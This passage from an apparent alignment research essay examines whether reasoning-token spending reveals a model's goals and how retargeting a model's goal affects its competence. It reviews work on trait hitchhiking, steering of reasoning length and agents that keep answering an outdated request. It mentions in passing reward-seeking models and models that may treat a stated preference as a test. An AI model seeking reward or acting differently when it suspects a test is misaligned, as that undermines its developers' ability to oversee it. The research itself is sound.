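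Whether brevity itself could become a goal depends partly on which traits spread during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, take a similar approach and arrive at the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that each attempt at a problem either shows or doesn't, it reduces to

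change in the trait's share = Cov(w, z)

Here z is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if not, and w is the factor by which a round of training changes that attempt's probability. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts include a remark about keeping the reasoning short. If training makes those attempts 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.95 times as likely, the share rises to 24%, and the covariance of z and w is 0.04. The share can rise even if the reward isn't based on the remark, as long as the reward favours attempts that happen to contain it. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. In models trained with GRPO, their estimates closely matched the changes they observed.

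The equation suggests that a length penalty gives a goal of brevity no advantage over a habit of brevity. If both lead to equally short and accurate traces, they earn the same reward and spread at the same rate, so whichever was more common at the start stays more common. A goal of brevity that never appears in an attempt has a covariance of zero and can't spread.

Training could favour a goal of brevity over a habit of stopping early if the goal worked in situations where the habit didn't. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that varied training favours reward-seeking over skills that each suit one kind of task, even when reward-seeking starts out rare. A length penalty on many kinds of task might favour a general goal of brevity for the same reason. But a habit of stopping early would also carry over between tasks, so the argument is weaker for length than for reward-seeking. Neither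 mathematical framework shows that any model has acquired brevity as a goal.

Researchers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method to test whether token spending reveals a model's goals. One copy of a reasoning model would learn that graders deduct points for long traces while users want thorough ones, and the other copy would learn the reverse. Longer traces in the second copy would suggest reward-seeking. If the lengths didn't differ, researchers could offer both copies a way to save tokens that was absent from their training, such as giving up one point of their score for a formula that halves the remaining work without changing accuracy. A model that pursues brevity has a reason to accept this trade, just as a person who hates arithmetic has a reason to buy a calculator, but a model with only a habit of writing briefly does not.

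Even if a model adopted the formula, making λ part of its own objective, we could not infer its goals from its trace lengths, because these would still depend only on the ratio V/λ.

### How to test the inference on a particular model

Before treating a model's token spending as evidence of its goals, researchers should measure its accuracy at several token budgets, for example 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, with about 25 attempts per problem at each. They should exclude problems on which accuracy doesn't rise with the budget, because more thinking can't make the preferred outcome more likely. The simplest way to equalise difficulty is to use the same problems for every outcome. To compare two subjects, such as charities and casinos, researchers need sets of problems on which accuracy rises with the budget at the same rate.

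They should then vary what is at stake. They would have the model rank possible outcomes in separate conversations, then give it each problem with a high-ranked outcome at stake, with a low-ranked one, and with none. They would keep the effort setting and the rest of the prompt the same so that λ stays fixed. Højmark and colleagues used training documents to put beliefs into their models, partly because a capable model may treat a preference stated in the prompt as a test. The same technique could make the stakes more believable than an imaginary sponsor would.

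Before interpreting the results, researchers need to know that the model can vary its effort on these problems. If it can, a plain request for more care should lengthen the traces and raise accuracy. This check could easily fail. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* found that a strongly worded appeal for effort brought no improvement on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, so it used writing tasks instead. If a model doesn't respond to a direct request, its failure to respond to a prompt about pandas is no evidence about its preferences. Lowering the effort setting may give the model more room to improve.

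The comparison also needs enough attempts. If a preferred outcome adds 10% to the value of a right answer, the best length in the worked example rises by only 95 tokens. When trace length typically varies by 600 tokens between attempts, a reliable test needs more than 600 attempts per outcome. Accuracy should also rise with length. If it doesn't, the model may only be writing the way people write when they care.

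If preferred outcomes lengthen the traces, a fixed bonus can distinguish between the explanations for the charity and the casino. Suppose the researchers add a bonus worth 1 to the model for every right answer in both subjects. The best length then rises by 1000 × ln((V + 1)/V), which depends on V but not on λ.

| Explanation | Rise in length, charity | Rise in length, casino |
|---|---|---|
| The charity matters more (values of 2 and 1) | 410 tokens | 690 tokens |
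| Both matter equally (1 and 1) | 690 tokens | 690 tokens |
| The casino matters more (1 and 3) | 690 tokens | 290 tokens |

The bonus makes less difference in the subject where a right answer was already worth more, just as an extra £100 matters less to someone expecting a £3,000 refund than to someone expecting £100. The calculation assumes the bonus is worth the same to the model in both subjects. Points the model can spend within the task would meet that assumption better than a promise of money.

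## Changing what effort is spent on without losing competence

Researchers may be able to change a model's goals even if they can't infer those goals from its token counts. An accountant who has spent years finding deductions for clients could move to the tax office and look for undeclared income instead. Most of the skill would carry over, though the accountant might not work as hard in the new job. When developers give a model a new goal, they likewise need to know whether it still has its abilities and whether it still uses them.

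### Wentworth's proposal and Shah's objections

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes pointing a system's internal search at a chosen goal. The plan assumes that the system has an internal concept close to the goal its developers want, such as what the user intends. It also assumes that training has produced a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal as input and looks for ways to reach it. Developers would probably have to redirect this search repeatedly during training, while it was only partly formed, so that the system didn't develop a different goal first.

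If the plan worked, it would solve one of the main problems in alignment, which is that a system may learn a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. The developers would still have to choose a good goal. Wentworth also doubted that the method was robust enough for a superintelligent system, in which a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

Shah thought that the systems that matter probably wouldn't work by general-purpose search, because search alone is slow. A system can't examine every possible plan, so it needs rules of thumb for which plans to consider. If it considers only ten plans and picks the best, most of the work is in coming up with those ten. For example, a model that has learned to plan cheap holidays might generate ten cheap itineraries. If developers changed only the goal used for the final choice, from price to comfort, the model would pick the most comfortable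 of the ten cheap itineraries.

Wentworth replied that a system can automatically generate heuristics for a new goal by solving an easier version of the problem. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which helps the system choose a direction. The same heuristic works for any two points in the maze, so it depends on the environment and not on the goal.

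Shah then asked why training would produce such general heuristics in a system that only ever pursues one goal, when heuristics tailored to that goal would be more efficient. Wentworth had in mind a different design that calls its search process repeatedly on new subproblems. Planning a trip, for example, requires finding a flight and then a hotel, so a search process that could handle only one goal would be little use. Retargeting would change the overall goal and leave the system free to set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that this design was plausible, but still expected real systems to be tuned to the domains they were trained on, with search playing a smaller part.

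Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. Its search could in principle pursue any goal, such as having as many pawns as possible, but its heuristics for judging positions are designed for winning, and its stored table of endgames would be useless for such a goal. The commenter expected the loss of such heuristics to multiply the work a system has to do. Suppose a plan has ten steps. If a heuristic leaves two sensible options at each step, there are about 1,000 plans to consider. If the heuristic no longer applies and three options remain at each step, there are about 59,000, so the same search needs about 58 times as much work to be equally thorough.

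If this system is allowed enough thinking, it is slower but just as competent, but under a fixed limit it will do worse. The commenter worried that retargeted systems would lose out to specialised ones. Another participant replied that retargeted systems might still pursue human values well enough if competition wasn't too intense.

### Skills that people have but don't use

Shah also asked whether someone who fully understood an adult human's brain and could edit it would be able to retarget that person, and expected not. Wentworth expected that they basically could, although the result would be quite unlike a normal person. Wentworth argued that people already take on almost arbitrary jobs, and that one person's recent work had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and making April Fools' jokes for a website.

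The list is good evidence that people can plan for many different goals. A job gives a person a new task that serves goals they already have, such as earning a salary or helping colleagues, rather than replacing those goals. Someone who didn't care about the 13 guests could have used the same planning ability to send them a list of hotels. In experiments on human effort, people often pass up demanding work they can do.

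Retargeting therefore has to set both what counts as success and how much success is worth. In the earlier example with a price of 0.0001 per token, the best length for a model that valued a right answer at 1 was 1,790 tokens, which gave it an 80% chance of being right. If the new goal made a right answer worth only 0.3, the best length would fall to about 590 tokens and the chance of being right to 57%, even though the model had lost no ability. This assumes that the model weighs value against cost as it runs. If it stops out of habit, the new value would make no difference, but the habit might suit the old tasks better than the new ones. Wentworth acknowledged that most people spend most of their time acting on stored answers and barely use their general-purpose search.

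Over a longer period, someone with a new goal may stop practising a skill and lose it. An accountant who moves to the tax office may be slower at finding deductions after ten years there. A model doesn't lose skills through disuse alone, because answering questions leaves its parameters unchanged, but further training for a new goal can cause it to lose them.

A new goal can affect how much a model thinks, when it stops and what its thinking is for. A model that checks tax returns, for example, might write 500 tokens per return instead of 2,000. It might stop at the first error or keep looking for others, and the average length could be the same either way. It might look for undeclared income instead of missed deductions. Evidence about one of these changes doesn't show whether the others happened. If a method makes the model write more, the extra text may not be about undeclared income,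 and a model that has fully adopted the new goal may still stop too early.

### Changing the amount of thinking from inside

In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models carry information about how long a trace will be before they write its first token. They trained a probe to predict trace length from a model's internal activity just after it had read a maths problem. Predicted and actual lengths correlated at above 0.8 for models ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. This doesn't show that the models had chosen a length, because hard problems get longer traces, so a probe that only recognised hard problems would also predict length well.

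To look for a causal effect, Sheng and colleagues subtracted a model's average activity on the easiest problems from its average activity on harder ones. They then added the resulting direction to the model's activity, or subtracted it, as the model worked. Subtracting it shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy, while the final answer stayed about as long as before. Adding a moderate amount lengthened the reasoning and raised average accuracy on three maths benchmarks by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest gain on any one benchmark was 5.8 points on AIME 2024, or fewer than two of the contest's 30 problems. Adding more of the direction didn't help further and sometimes made results worse.

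The direction came from comparing hard problems with easy ones, so it may represent the model's estimate of a problem's difficulty. In the stopping rule, a higher estimate could change the expected progress from further thinking without changing the value of success or the cost per step. A developer who used the direction to make a model work longer for a new goal might then be raising its difficulty estimate for every problem, which could change the model's methods as well as its trace length.

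Researchers could separate difficulty from length by comparing easy problems that take many steps, such as adding up a long column of small numbers, with hard problems that have short solutions, such as some riddles. A direction that represents planned length should be stronger for the addition problems than for the riddles, and the reverse should hold for a direction that represents difficulty.

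A similar experiment had the opposite effect on accuracy. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025), probes on the best of 60 models predicted how difficult competition maths problems are for people, with a correlation of 0.88. Steering a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, towards "easier" then shortened its outputs and raised its accuracy. In one example, the unsteered model repeated a single word until it reached the length limit, while the steered model wrote code and got the right answer. Removing text lowers accuracy only if the text was useful. Sheng and colleagues likewise found that they could shorten reasoning on easy questions considerably without making the answers worse.

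Sheng and colleagues traced part of the effect to the marker that ends the reasoning. Subtracting the direction made the model more likely to produce this marker, and adding it had the opposite effect. The direction may therefore change how much the model thinks largely by changing when it stops.

### Stopping sooner or reasoning better

When a model gives a right answer after a short trace, it may have reasoned more directly than usual, or it may have stopped where it would normally have kept checking. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, separated these possibilities by comparing pairs of runs on the same question. They let a low- or medium-effort run finish, cut off a high-effort run at the same number of tokens, and checked which answer the model favoured at that point. They tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on 198 graduate-level science questions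 and 500 questions on a wider range of subjects.

The lower-effort runs were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate. But this comparison was at the point where the lower-effort runs ended on their own, presumably once they had an answer, and the high-effort runs may not have finished by then. Carlon and colleagues therefore also compared all the runs at 512 tokens. Most of the lower-effort advantage at that length came from questions on which the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not. When both were still reasoning, the differences were small and went in both directions. High effort could still be more accurate if allowed to finish.

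So the effort setting seems to affect mainly when these models stop. It also changes length much more here than in the arithmetic that Hu and Wang tested. In 14% to 74% of pairs, depending on the model, the test and the setting, the lower-effort run had finished by 512 tokens and the high-effort run had not.

A prompt can sometimes change how a model reasons as well as when it stops. Carlon and colleagues told another model, Qwen3-14B, to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer. Accuracy at 512 tokens rose from 59.7% to 63.5% on the wider set of questions. It was still 2.7 points higher among pairs in which neither run had finished, so the instruction had evidently changed the reasoning itself. Its benefit at 2,048 tokens was uncertain.

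Announcing a token limit had less effect, shortening traces by 12–17% with no consistent gain in accuracy at the same length. Trace length depended little on the size of the limit. When the announced limit rose 32-fold, the median trace on the science questions grew only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens.

If a new goal has only made a model stop sooner, more tokens should restore its performance, though perhaps not fully once the model has committed to a wrong answer. Carlon and colleagues took unfinished Qwen traces that were leading to wrong answers and either asked for an answer at once or let the model continue for a long time. The model gave the right answer in 20–30% of cases when it had to answer at once, and in 27–38% when it continued. In 36–56% of the continuations, it kept the original wrong answer. Extra tokens at the end of a trace may therefore help less than tokens the model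 would have used before settling on an answer.

### How retraining can disrupt allocation

Steering and effort settings don't change a model's parameters, but training for a new goal does, and it can alter how the model divides its tokens among problems. One common method, distillation, trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger model's reasoning traces. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared DeepSeek-R1 with six of its students and with the same six models before distillation.

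| Models | Correlation of token counts with human times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| Students | 0.34 | 90.0% |
| The same models before distillation | 0.53 | 85.7% |

After distillation, the student models wrote long traces like their teacher's and were more accurate than before. A model can therefore become more competent while distributing its tokens less like the human pattern.

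Distillation must have lengthened some traces more than others, because the correlation fell. Hu and colleagues propose instead that students inflate every trace by a fixed factor, regardless of the problem. The students did use about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as the models before distillation. But the researchers calculated the correlation from the logarithm of each token count, and multiplying every count by 2.44 adds the same amount to every logarithm, so the correlation would have stayed at 0.53. The 2.44 figure doesn't show how the increase varied between traces because it comes from averages for whole models.

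A model should spend its tokens on what is hard for the model, so matching people less closely does not necessarily make its allocation worse. After distillation, the students' allocation also resembled their teacher's slightly less than before, though that difference could be due to chance. In retargeting, a model trained on long traces for a new goal may learn to write at length without learning where length helps.

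Retraining can also make a model stop reasoning even though it still can. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, trained four small reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no separate reasoning traces. One of them, Qwen3-8B, improved at chemistry but stopped writing reasoning traces for chemistry questions. On school-level maths problems, which were not part of the training, it wrote a complete trace only 60% of the time. When it did, it was right 98% of the time. Its overall accuracy on the maths problems was 80%, which implies that it was right on about 53% of those where it did not write a complete trace.

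The model seems to have competence it isn't using, though the 98% isn't necessarily what it would score if it always reasoned, because the problems that still prompted a trace may have been easier. Twist and colleagues' attempts to prevent the problem give better evidence. The training data contained an empty block where the reasoning would normally go, and standard training taught the model to reproduce it. When the researchers left this block out of the training objective, Qwen3-8B kept writing traces for most maths problems and still improved at chemistry. The remedy worked less well for Olmo-3-7B, which often left its traces incomplete.

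### Agents that answer the old request

A model can think for long enough and stop at a sensible point but still pursue the wrong goal. *STEERSEARCH* (Thakur, Liao et al., 2026) tested search agents, which look up information as they reason, by changing the request partway through. In one example, an agent identifies the Harlem Globetrotters as Louis Dunbar's team, and the user then asks how many countries the team has played in. Agents trained only on fixed questions sometimes found the evidence for the new request but answered the earlier one.

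The researchers trained other agents with SteerSearch, a method in which some requests change during the search. They compared the two kinds of agent on questions adapted from the same four datasets.

| Agent | Original questions | Request changes during the search | All parts given at the start | First part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, fixed questions | 33.9% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 55.4% |
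| Qwen2.5-3B, SteerSearch | 36.1% | 31.3% | 30.6% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, fixed questions | 41.5% | 36.6% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, SteerSearch | 42.3% | 44.6% | 38.7% | 63.1% |

When the agents had to answer only the first part, the two kinds of training gave similar results, so both kinds of agent could search for the answer to a simple question and give it. But because the first part is easier than the later ones, these results don't show that the agents trained on fixed questions could have answered the final request.

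The results with all parts given at the start weaken the explanation that agents stick to an old goal. The smaller agent trained on fixed questions scored only 16.5% in that condition, even though nothing changed partway through, so most of its trouble seems to come from handling a chain of requests. The corresponding Qwen3-4B agent did slightly better when the request changed during the search than when all parts were given at the start. However, leaving a finished answer to an earlier request in the text did more harm than leaving unfinished reasoning there, as expected if agents do stick to an old goal.

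SteerSearch training helped agents follow new requests without making them worse at ordinary questions. Larger models may need less of this training. Among agents trained only on fixed questions, accuracy with changing requests rose from 15.1% at 7 billion parameters to 35.0% at 14 billion. Even the 14-billion-parameter models are small compared with leading models.

Wentworth proposed changing the target of a search process inside the model, but Thakur and colleagues changed only the request in the text. An agent might have had the same goal throughout, to do what the user asks, and misjudged which request was current.

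### Telling lost competence from unused competence

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a model may fail consistently because its capability is limited rather than because it lacks the goal. A retargeted model may also fail consistently because it stops too early.

Suppose a model has learned to check tax returns for missed deductions, and developers retarget it to look for undeclared income. Researchers first measure its accuracy on both goals without controlling how long its reasoning is. They then make it produce as much reasoning on the new goal as it did on the old one, for instance by blocking the marker that ends the reasoning.

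| Goal | Tokens per return | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 2,000, chosen by the model | 80% |
| New | 500, chosen by the model | 55% |
| New | 2,000, enforced | 76% |

The total loss is 25 percentage points, which divides into two parts:

80 − 55 = (76 − 55) + (80 − 76) = 21 + 4

The model recovered 21 of the 25 lost points by thinking for longer, so that part of the drop came from how it allocated effort. The other 4 points were still missing at the old token budget and count as lost competence. A developer who saw only the fall from 80% to 55% might retrain the model when a higher effort setting would fix most of the problem, though it would use four times as many tokens.

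Enforcing a budget can itself change accuracy, so researchers should also enforce it on the old goal. If that raised accuracy from 80% to 83%, the loss of competence would be 7 points (83 − 76). Allocation would then account for 18 of the 21 points, because the other 3 would come from enforcing the budget, which helps on either goal. Researchers should also match the budget for each return. If a model used 500 tokens on simple returns and 5,000 on complicated ones, making it use 2,000 on every return would not reproduce its old budget.

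Even the remaining 4 points might not be a permanent loss. As the Stockfish example suggests, a model without its old heuristics may just need longer. Researchers could check by raising the budget further.

| Enforced tokens | Old goal | New goal, if progress is slower | New goal, if an ability is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| 4,000 | 83% | 81% | 77% |
| 8,000 | 84% | 84% | 77% |

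If more thinking closes the accuracy gap between the new goal and the old one, the model is still competent but less efficient. If accuracy on the new goal levels off below the old goal's however long the model thinks, researchers could borrow from Everitt and colleagues and test each component skill separately, such as finding the relevant entry or adding up the income, to see which one is missing.

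### Matching the difficulty of the tasks

This comparison is valid only if the old and new tasks are equally difficult for a model that has never pursued either goal. If undeclared income is harder to find than missed deductions, retargeting may not explain any of the 4 points. The simplest way to match difficulty is to build pairs of tax returns that contain the same figures and need the same number of steps. One return omits a payment the taxpayer received, and the other omits an allowable expense of the same size.

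Where such pairs aren't possible, researchers can estimate difficulty from other models' results. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, did this with 32 models on programming, maths and logic problems. They gave each problem a difficulty b and each model an ability θ, so that

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A model that is right 80% of the time has a θ about 1.39 above the difficulty b. If b rises by 0.23, its accuracy falls to 76%, so a small mismatch in difficulty could produce the whole 4-point loss. Ready-made labels are too rough to detect a mismatch this small. Gjølbye and colleagues' difficulty estimates correlated at only 0.42 to 0.56 with labels such as contest ratings.

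Trace length isn't a reliable measure of difficulty either. Gjølbye and colleagues tracked models' internal activity during writing and removed the effect of length. In competitive programming, the internal states of all six reasoning models followed a more direct path on harder problems, whereas matched models without reasoning training showed almost no relation between directness and difficulty. Two sets of tasks could therefore produce traces of the same length and still differ in difficulty.

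As in the comparison of charities and casinos, accuracy also has to rise with length at the same rate on both sets. Suppose an untouched model is right on 80% of each set at 2,000 tokens, but at 500 tokens it is right on 75% of the old tasks and 55% of the new ones. Stopping at 500 tokens would then lower accuracy by 5 points on the old tasks and 25 on the new ones, even without any retargeting.

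A further check is to retarget models in both directions, moving one group from deductions to undeclared income and another the opposite way. If the income tasks are harder by d points and retargeting lowers competence by c points in either direction, the first group's loss at the full budget is c + d and the second's is c − d. The average of the two is c. Losses of 4 points in both directions would indicate a real loss of competence, while a loss of 4 in one direction and a gain of 4 in the other would indicate only a difference in difficulty. Reliably distinguishing 76% from 80% takes about 1,700 returns for each goal, or fewer if the returns are closely paired.

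Finally, researchers should check whether the wrong answers would have been right under the old goal. At the full budget, the model is wrong on 24% of returns. If it correctly reports a missed deduction on 3% of returns when it should have reported undeclared income, then up to 3 of the 4 points may come from pursuing the old goal. Researchers should address those mistakes with better retargeting, perhaps with training like Thakur and colleagues', because the model still has the skill but is using it for the wrong purpose.
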